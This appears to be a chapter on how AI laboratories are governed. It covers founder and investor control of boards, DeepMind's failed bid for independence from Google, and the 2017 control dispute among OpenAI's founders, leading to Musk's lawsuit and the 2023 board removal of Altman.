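The independent director's tie-breaking vote is designed for disputes between founders and investors, not disputes between founders. Suppose the two founders on a five-person board disagree about which of them should be chief executive. The two investors need only one founder's vote to form a majority, so the independent director's vote may not matter. Conflict between founders therefore tends to give power to whichever group is united, often the investors. Charities that control AI companies depart even further from this model, because their boards are not meant to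 include investor representatives. Independent directors may hold a majority by themselves, so they don't need anyone else's agreement, and no director with money at stake shares the blame for their decisions.

Ewens and Malenko also studied what determines whether founders or investors control a startup's board. Amazon's cloud computing service, introduced in 2006, let some kinds of startup rent computers instead of buying them. Compared with other startups, these became less likely to have investor-controlled boards, which is consistent with founders trading control for money. Training large AI models requires enormous spending before there is much to sell, so by the same logic, investors should dominate the boards of AI laboratories.

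Founders' bargaining power depends on both how much money the company needs and how much investors want to invest in it. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60 percent of startups first funded in 2003, but in only about 25 percent of those first funded in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link the decline to a growing supply of private capital. Founders of AI laboratories need more money than almost any founders in the study, but they also have more investors competing to provide it, so the study gives reasons to expect either stronger or weaker investor control of their boards.

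### Founders who keep control and founders who are replaced

A startup needs money and talent to grow, and founders often have to give up some control to attract them. Wasserman (2017) calls this the founder's "control dilemma" in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*. Among the 6,130 American startups in the study, those where a founder still controlled the board or served as chief executive were significantly less valuable.

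Axios' *The founder control premium* (2021) describes the opposite pattern among the best-known companies. Investors no longer seemed to pay less for a company because its founder controlled it, and Tesla, for example, traded at a premium. Both findings can be right, because Wasserman's sample consists of thousands of ordinary startups, while Axios had a handful of giants in mind. When many investors want to own a company, founder control can also be a result of its high value rather than a cause. Most AI laboratories with a famous founder are probably closer to the giants in this respect.

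A lower company value may not be a failure for a mission-driven company. A founder who turns down a lucrative deal because it conflicts with the mission and one who turns it down out of vanity would both appear in Wasserman's data as founders who kept control of a less valuable company.

The effect of a board replacing a founder is harder to measure, because troubled companies replace founders more often. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) covers 11,929 venture-backed startups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15 percent had replaced at least one founder, and almost 40 percent of the replaced founders seem to have stayed on in another role. The companies that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or be sold. That could mean that replacing founders does harm, or only that these companies were already in trouble.

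To separate the two, Ewens and Marx used changes to non-compete law in 14 states, which made replacement easier or harder but had nothing to do with how a particular startup was doing. Some states made non-compete clauses easier to enforce, which made it harder to hire an experienced executive away from another company, and founders there became less likely to lose their jobs. Other states made the clauses harder to enforce, and replacements became more common. The changes came at different times, so Ewens and Marx could compare startups that faced a new law with startups that did not. If companies did better where the law had made replacement easier, the replacements were probably the reason.

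On this comparison the result reversed, and replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely. The effect was stronger for founders in top executive jobs and seemed stronger if the founder then left the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) summarizes an earlier working paper that also found large improvements after prominent investors replaced a chief executive, usually with an outsider who had run a startup.

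The method assumes that non-compete laws affect a startup's success only through the replacement of founders. They probably affect it in other ways too, since a state that stops enforcing non-competes also makes it easier to hire engineers. The estimate also applies mainly to companies where the supply of executives determined whether the founder was replaced, not to those that would have kept or dismissed the founder under any law. Ewens and Marx (2018) disclose in the journal version that an investment firm that Ewens advises and invests in provided the underlying data. This is relevant because the result favors investors' interventions, but it is not a reason to dismiss the finding.

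Employees also leave startups at a significantly higher rate after the loss of a founder, according to *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau. The study matches employees to employers in census records and pays particular attention to founders who died prematurely, since a death is unlikely to result from the company's performance. The effect was larger in older and larger startups and among employees who had worked with the founder longer.

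These findings are compatible, because Ewens and Marx's method picks out replacements where a good successor was available, while a founder's death usually leaves no successor in place. Dismissing a founder with no agreed successor is more like a death than like the replacements they studied. Few people have run anything like an AI laboratory, and the employees most attached to a founder can often find another job within days. The positive effect of replacement may therefore not carry over to these laboratories. Even if it does, a better chance of a listing or a sale is weak evidence that an organization will serve a purpose other than profit.

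### Teams that mix a mission with a business

A few studies examine organizations with two purposes, mostly in finance. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared two Bolivian lenders, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, which grew out of nonprofits and made small loans to poor people on commercial terms. BancoSol hired experienced people, some from banking and some from social and development work. The two groups came to distrust each other, and their conflict disrupted the business and drove people out. Caja Los Andes had much less trouble. It mostly hired young graduates with little experience in either field, trained them itself and stressed doing the job well.

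A comparison of two lenders can't establish that hiring made the difference, because they differed in other ways too. But the study is a rare close look at how a dual mission leads to conflict among staff, as people hired for different purposes began to see each other as the problem. AI laboratories recruit much as BancoSol did, since they want both experienced product managers and researchers who worry about what the products might do. They could not easily copy Caja Los Andes, because they compete for people with rare skills and settled opinions. They could instead hire people who agree with the mission, which may reduce conflict but also excludes those who would object if the mission were wrong.

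Mixed aims can also affect whether an organization gets started. *Arriving at the Starting Line* (Almandoz, 2012) studied groups trying to open local banks in the United States. Groups with stronger roots in their community were more likely to succeed, while a strongly financial outlook could help or hurt. This is some evidence that a social commitment can help a new business. However, a local bank attracts deposits partly through community ties, and a laboratory selling AI models worldwide has no obvious equivalent.

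Research on companies owned by foundations is more encouraging about how long a mission-minded owner can last. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others and found that they changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. But founders have typically given foundations businesses that already worked, which may explain part of the longer survival. A foundation also keeps control most easily when the company can pay for its own growth. An AI laboratory that has to raise billions from outsiders every year or so cannot, and each round lets new investors ask for more control. Survival under the same owner also doesn't show that a company has stayed faithful to its purpose, especially where, as at Novo Nordisk, the purpose seldom reduces profit by much.

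Mission-driven founders could also borrow from venture capital contracts that make some rights depend on what the company achieves. Kaplan and Stromberg found that 17 percent of rounds made some right, such as votes, board seats or further funding, depend on the company's financial results, and 9 percent made one depend on other achievements. In one round, the investors would gain voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure. Founders could similarly write a clause that moves votes to trustees if the company breaks a stated commitment. The difficulty is choosing an event that a court could verify. It could easily verify that earnings fell below a certain figure, and perhaps that the company released a model without running a test it had promised. It would be harder to verify that the company had lost sight of its purpose, because the founders would be fighting about that very question.

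## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. In January 2014 they sold the company to Google, for about £400 million according to press reports at the time. Fear of Google's lead then became one motive for founding OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had their own worries, so they asked Google for promises before the sale and spent years afterwards trying to make those promises more binding.

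### The ethics board

Google could give DeepMind more money and computing power than a laboratory with almost no products was likely to find elsewhere. In return, the founders asked for limits on what Google could do with their work. Hassabis later said that Google had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence use. Google also promised an ethics board.

Neither Google nor DeepMind published a list of the ethics board's members. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that the board met only once, in 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The Economist's magazine 1843 had reported in 2019 that the founders had a written contract, the "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would put the board in control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Both reports may be right, since the contract could have given the board this power even if it met only once.

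If 1843's account is correct, the contract resembles a clause that moves votes to trustees when an agreed event occurs, and it depends just as heavily on the choice of event. People in the field disagree about what counts as AGI, so Google and DeepMind could have argued for years over whether a system qualified while Google went on selling it. The board would also have had no clear say over earlier decisions, such as a military contract or a merger with another laboratory.

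Enforcement would have been difficult too. After the sale, Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and could replace its directors, so DeepMind was unlikely to sue its parent. The founders might have sued if they had signed the contract personally, but they would have been suing the company that paid for their research. Nobody else was in a position to object to a breach, as an attorney general can when a charity breaks its terms, and the public had never seen the contract's terms.

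Other founders have won stronger terms when selling their companies. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the published merger agreement set up an independent board with authority over the company's social mission. That board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. The suits did not end the dispute, but the directors could take the agreement to court, and outsiders could read it and judge for themselves who had broken it.

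DeepMind's health business built Streams, an app used in several British hospitals that alerts staff to urgent cases using live patient data. According to MIT Technology Review, DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company. In 2018 the founders announced that Google would take over Streams. The takeover did not prove that anyone had misused the data, but it gave Google control of a product that hospitals had accepted partly because Google would not control it.

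DeepMind had also appointed a panel of outsiders in 2016 to review its health work. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* describes the panel's end in April 2019, following a Wall Street Journal report that its members had disagreed with the company over their access to information and the weight of their recommendations. Earlier that month, Google had abandoned a separate advisory council for its own AI work amid protests over several of the members. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that the council, which was to have eight members and meet four times in 2019, lasted little more than a week. Google could dissolve both bodies because it had created one and owned the company that created the other, and neither had independent legal standing.

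### The proposals for a separate structure

The founders seem to have decided fairly early that they needed more than an advisory board. According to the Times, they tried to break away from Google in 2017, but Google raised pay and share awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Negotiations over a new structure continued for several more years. DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. In a partial spinout, DeepMind would have become a separate company in which Google kept a stake. The nonprofit form would have given DeepMind more independence, because its directors would have owed their loyalty to a stated purpose rather than to Google. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's report,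 later described one version of the plan as a "global interest company" in her book *Supremacy* (2024).

The founders' argument was about who should hold power over the technology. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense for a company into which it had put so much money, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, more than the reported purchase price. Its accounts for that year also show that its parent waived about £1.1 billion of debt, and DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. (Alphabet is the parent company that Google created for itself in 2015.)

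Both sides had a reasonable case. Google had bought DeepMind, had covered its losses for years, and would have given up control for nothing in return. For the founders, dependence on Google's money was a large part of the problem, because a laboratory that gets nearly all its funding from one company will find it hard to refuse that company anything. A new legal structure would not have ended this dependence, since even an independent board would have had to ask Google for several hundred million pounds a year or find other investors, who would probably have wanted board seats and votes themselves.

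Google called off the talks in late April 2021. According to Singh, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had asked for people outside Google who could overrule the company.

The founders' bargaining position was strongest in 2014, before they signed, when Google wanted the company and, by several accounts, Facebook was interested too. After the sale, they had no shares in DeepMind to vote, and Google could take away any seats they held. They could still threaten to resign and take researchers with them. That threat was serious in a field with so few experts, but it was hard to use to win governance changes because Google could respond by offering more money. If the Times is right, Google did that in 2017. Staff who care about the governance structure may still accept a large raise, and then they have more to lose by leaving.

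Most public knowledge of the talks comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and more of them seem to have been on DeepMind's side than on Google's. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with others, according to *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby's employer. The book should therefore be a good guide to what Hassabis wanted and why, but a weaker one to what Google's executives thought they had agreed to.

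### Suleyman's removal and departure

DeepMind lost one of its founders, Suleyman, during the talks. He had led its applied work, including the health business. Bloomberg reported in August 2019 that the company had placed him on leave after controversy over some of the projects he led. The company said publicly that he was taking time out after ten hectic years. In December 2019 he announced that he was leaving for a job at Google that included AI policy.

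The Wall Street Journal gave a different explanation in January 2021, reporting that DeepMind had taken away most of Suleyman's management duties in 2019 after employees complained that he bullied staff. DeepMind and Google confirmed that an outside lawyer had investigated complaints about his management, and said he had since taken professional development training and was not managing large teams. Suleyman said he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard and that his management style was at times not constructive, and he apologized to those affected. He left Google in 2022 and cofounded another AI company, Inflection.

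None of these statements attributes his departure to a disagreement over the mission or a quarrel with Hassabis or Legg. On the public evidence, the conflict was mainly between a founder and the people who worked for him. His move may still have weakened the case for independence, because Google had hired one of the three people who had asked for it, but no public account establishes that it did.

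The episode also shows that the first account of a founder's departure can be unreliable. For about 17 months, the official account was that a tired founder had taken a break and then changed jobs. Anyone compiling statistics on founder departures in 2020 would probably have recorded this one as an ordinary career move.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described this as Google's latest move to keep up with its rivals. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, and Jeff Dean, a cofounder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist.

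The merger ended any realistic prospect of a separate DeepMind. A subsidiary with its own staff and research agenda can in principle leave, but a unit that builds the models behind Google's search engine and phones cannot easily do so. However, the merger also put Demis Hassabis, who had failed to make DeepMind independent, in charge of nearly all of Google's advanced AI research. He probably had more influence over how a large company develops AI than he would have had as head of a small independent institute.

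The promise about military use weakened during this period. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The post explaining the change, which Hassabis coauthored, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its technology, and several employees have publicly said they resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The deal probably covers DeepMind's work, since DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's main series of AI models. An outside board with a veto might have stopped these decisions, or might have agreed with Hassabis that circumstances had changed, but either way the public could have sought an explanation from someone other than Google.

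### Who governs the mission now

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, had worked there for 13 years and took over as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the memos announcing the change, Pichai and Hassabis presented it as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on the larger questions about AGI. Hassabis wrote that he had decided it was the right time to hand over his operational duties.

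Others connected Hassabis's stepping down as DeepMind's CEO with Google's troubles. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch and that the company had lost prominent researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google did not attribute the change to the delays. Both explanations could be true, since Hassabis could have wanted the new job and Google could also have wanted a different manager.

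Hassabis's title of chair suggests more power than the memos describe. A company's chair usually leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but neither memo mentions a board at Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research", and Kavukcuoglu does not report to Hassabis. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that without its own chief executive the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend."

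Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity "does not change", in a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but formal authority over the mission now runs from him to Pichai and then to Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through supervoting shares, so any founders who have the final word over DeepMind's mission are Google's, not DeepMind's. Alphabet is also a conventional Delaware corporation, so its directors have no separate duty to the mission.

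In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, where its own and outside researchers will discuss the biggest questions about AGI. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum intended to make academic research accessible to the public. Its purpose differs from that of the 2014 ethics board, which was supposed to oversee the use of the technology.

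### Two founders who stayed

By the standards of ordinary startups, DeepMind's founding team was very stable. All three founders were still in their jobs almost nine years after they started. If founders left independently at Carta's rates, a team of three would have a 7 to 19 percent chance of staying intact that long. Hassabis and Legg stayed through both the failed talks and the merger.

Google's ownership probably helped limit conflict among the founders. They no longer had equity in DeepMind to fight over, Google paid the bills, and someone above them could always settle a dispute about rank. Staying also gave Hassabis the resources for AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He may well have judged that he could do more good by staying at Google, even without a veto, than by leaving and losing access to its computers.

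That judgment depended on Hassabis remaining in charge. His influence over Google's AI came from his job, his reputation and his colleagues' trust, and the influence that came with the job passed to someone else in August 2026. The independent board the founders wanted would have kept its powers regardless of who ran the laboratory.

On the day Hassabis changed roles, Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google is a founding investor and will supply computing power. So Google was willing to fund a mission-driven company that it did not own, at least when the people involved were leaving anyway. DeepMind's founders might have got similar terms in 2014 by selling Google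 a minority stake, though probably for much less money. Google had no need to offer such terms once it owned all of DeepMind.

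## The fight for control among OpenAI's founders, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI's founders tried to build a laboratory that nobody could buy, unlike DeepMind, whose founders gave up control when they sold it. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI as a charity in Delaware, because they thought someone other than Google should develop AGI. Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator, Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a researcher at Google. OpenAI (2025) named these four as its founders in a court filing. OpenAI's launch announcement also listed seven researchers and engineers as founding members, but the published emails about control are almost all between the four and Musk's staff.

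### A charity with few written rules

Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would fund AI research for the public's benefit and not for private gain. It would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the phrase "when applicable" left the founders free to decide later what to publish.

Altman and Musk became co-chairs. A month before the launch, Altman had proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. Any technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's approval before release. The plan did not cover which founder would lead, what the founders owed each other, or whether OpenAI had to remain a charity. Musk doubted the legal form from the start, and told Altman in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be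 better.

At its launch, OpenAI announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had asked for a number that size and promised by email to cover whatever others did not give. The charity received about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave about $38 million of that, or 29 percent, including $5 million a quarter for part of 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent his lawsuit to trial, lists his contributions among the undisputed facts. His share was larger in the early years. In notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman recorded Musk complaining in November 2017 that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash.

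In 2017, Elon Musk provided most of OpenAI's funding, while Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever led the research. Either side could have done OpenAI serious damage by leaving.

### The terms Musk wanted

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. In July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as go-between, that Musk had told him a charity had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. In August an OpenAI program beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

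The founders broadly agreed to create a company, but not on who would own and run it. After talking to Brockman and Sutskever in late August, Zilis told Musk that they could accept him having nearly full control if he worked on OpenAI for five to ten hours a week, but that they wanted an ironclad agreement that his control would end after two or three years. Brockman was inclined to split the shares equally, though Zilis thought he and Sutskever might settle for stakes a little above a tenth of Musk's. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

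In early September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Just over a week later he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would have a quarter of the votes.

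However, his terms also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new director. On a seven-seat board that meant six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their majority indefinitely. The other three directors could also have blocked additions, but that would have left him in control. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which OpenAI describes as its proposed future structure.

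### The "Honest Thoughts" email

Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email he and Brockman had written together, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had nearly made a final commitment the day before and had kept quiet about their doubts for fear of harming the relationship.

Their main objection was that the deal gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. They disagreed with his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual and resignation would be a weak threat. They added that Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and that it made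 no sense to respond by creating a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

They also did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They blamed themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years distract them from the question of control. They asked for all four founders to meet that day.

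Musk answered nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough." He told them they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a charity, but he would not fund it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to Zilis, Altman also said that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to think.

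### Tesla and Musk's exit

In October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the charity by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and signing a non-solicit agreement, which would bar them from recruiting colleagues if they left. They never agreed, and by early November they were privately considering removing him from the board. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote in his notes, but he also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. They kept him on the board and tried to raise more donations.

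Musk had begun proposing that OpenAI join Tesla, his electric car company, which he said could provide a billion-dollar budget immediately. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, later made the case in an email that Musk endorsed. Karpathy argued that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete with Google, whereas sales of self-driving cars might eventually pay for research on that scale. But Tesla's directors owe a duty to its shareholders, which could conflict with OpenAI's mission, a problem Brockman and Sutskever had raised in September about a smaller deal. According to OpenAI, its team also did not want to work at Tesla.

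For a few weeks in January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, until Musk and the others lost interest in the idea. At the end of the month he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned from the board on February 20. The public explanation, that Tesla's growing work on AI might create a conflict of interest, was true but left out the failed negotiations. He promised to keep donating and paid almost $10 million more toward OpenAI's rent, the last of it in September 2020.

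OpenAI went ahead with a for-profit subsidiary without Musk. In March 2018 Altman described plans for a commercial venture to Microsoft, whose chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal email whether the big donors knew. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the subsidiary that August and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. The subsidiary would cap investors' earnings and be controlled by the charity. Musk's only response was to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. The charity then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. According to OpenAI, Musk turned down several offers of shares.

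### Personal power and the mission

Most of the 2017 dispute was process conflict, because the founders agreed on starting a company but fought over who would run it. It was also status conflict, since they were competing for the title of chief executive. By September the dispute had become personal too. Musk said he felt like a fool, and Altman was unsure whether to trust two of his cofounders. Task conflict came later, over whether to join Tesla and whether donations could be enough.

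It is less clear whether the founders disagreed about the mission. Brockman and Sutskever thought that who controlled AGI was the most important part of the mission, so they saw a dispute over board seats as a dispute about OpenAI's purpose. They probably meant it, since they objected to a deal that would have given them shares in a promising company. But Brockman was also thinking about money. That September he wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk said that he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it, and by OpenAI's account he also said that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. He may also have believed that he was the safest person to be in charge.

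### What a founders' agreement could have done

OpenAI's founders had no shares to vest in 2017 because it was a charity. But Musk could stop his quarterly gifts, which gave him leverage over his cofounders similar to what a company has over a founder with unvested shares. With his October demands, he tried to tie Brockman and Sutskever to OpenAI by contract rather than through vesting. All the founders could have vested their shares in the proposed company, but that would not have addressed the objection to Musk's control.

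The problem doesn't seem to have been a tied vote, which a charity's board can resolve by adopting a deadlock rule. Brockman thought the others might be able to overrule Musk, and they discussed removing him. But a vote could not make Musk fund the research, and he could not force the others to carry it out. A rule made in advance might still have helped with the legal form. For example, the founders could have agreed that OpenAI would set up a company only if directors with no stake in it approved.

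A written agreement would have been the most useful of the three, particularly on the terms of Musk's gifts. The order published by FindLaw describes a donor who paid for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, on condition that the money would go to another medical school if the university broke the terms. A court let the donor sue when a dispute arose. Musk could have asked for similar terms, under which his gifts would go to another AI charity if OpenAI moved its research into a for-profit company. Such a condition would have been much easier to enforce than a general promise to benefit humanity.

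Musk's way of giving would have complicated this, because he donated through Y Combinator's charity and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, where the fund legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it goes. He would have needed a separate contract with OpenAI. A charity's directors are also limited in what they can promise, because they must still act for its purposes if circumstances change. And in 2015 the founders might not have agreed to rule out a for-profit company, since Musk had suggested one.

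I don't think such an agreement would have kept the four together, because in September 2017 they could not agree on the terms under which any one person could control the company. It might have shortened the lawsuit, though. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk had given so much money without a written contract. His lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", and the judge replied, "That is just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

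### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in California state court in February 2024 and dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing. He sued again in federal court in August and eventually brought 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed half of them, including breach of an express contract and racketeering. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case went on, writing that whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In October 2025 Musk dropped his implied contract claim and relied instead on unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly profited from his contributions.

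A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it for that purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk, like most donors, had no right to sue to enforce such a duty, particularly because the intermediaries had owned the money and the gifts carried no restrictions. In January 2026 the judge ruled that a person who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, and let a jury decide whether Musk had created one. Under this ruling, founders who donate to their own charities may be able to sue, at least in California.

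The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk testified that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. Former directors described dismissing Altman in 2023. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and order the defendants to return up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

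Musk's lawyers quoted a 2017 note in which Brockman wrote that he could not claim to be committed to the charity, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation. Brockman had told Zilis in September 2017 that he would like to continue with the charity, and in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain one. OpenAI replied that the note was about whether to accept Musk's October terms, which were never accepted, and that Musk had supported a for-profit company as long as he ran it. It published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk talked of moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something" and of keeping the charity "in some form".

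The notes are good evidence that Brockman was not fully frank with Musk. They are weaker evidence of a binding promise that OpenAI would remain only a charity, since Musk himself had registered a company for OpenAI. Musk had a better argument about what happened to the charity afterwards. No evidence suggests that Altman told him the specifics of the investors' profit cap or that nearly all the charity's assets had moved to the company. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no conclusive document or contract had emerged.

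On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide any of this. They concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than the three-year time limit. The evidence for this included the 2018 draft terms and Musk's public comment in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, along with one accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

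The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman broke one. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor of Musk's company xAI. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Appeals there often take more than a year, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk's appeal would be difficult, because when he learned of the conduct is a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

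## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to a plan that could have given one person control of AGI. After Musk left in 2018, they and Sam Altman were the three founders still on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with three outside directors to dismiss Altman as chief executive and to remove both Altman and Brockman from the board. Altman returned as chief executive five days later.

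### A board of six

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal powers. The nonprofit had controlled the for-profit subsidiary since 2019, so its board could hire and dismiss the chief executive of the whole organization. No shareholders could vote the directors out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, according to press reports at the time, but had no board seat or vote. When it announced Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most of its directors were independent and that the independent directors owned no equity in the company.

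The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn, left because he had investments in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, the go-between in the 2017 negotiations, resigned shortly before Musk announced xAI. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. The board had not replaced them by November, so six members remained: the three founders and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

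On a board of nine, dismissing Altman would have taken five votes if everyone took part. On the board of six that remained after the departures, it took four, so the independent directors needed only one founder to join them. Sutskever said under oath in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had not thought it feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", a condition the departures created.

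The majority could easily have been lost. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticizing OpenAI and praising its competitor Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. If she had left, the three founders would have outnumbered the two remaining independent directors.

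### From Friday to Tuesday

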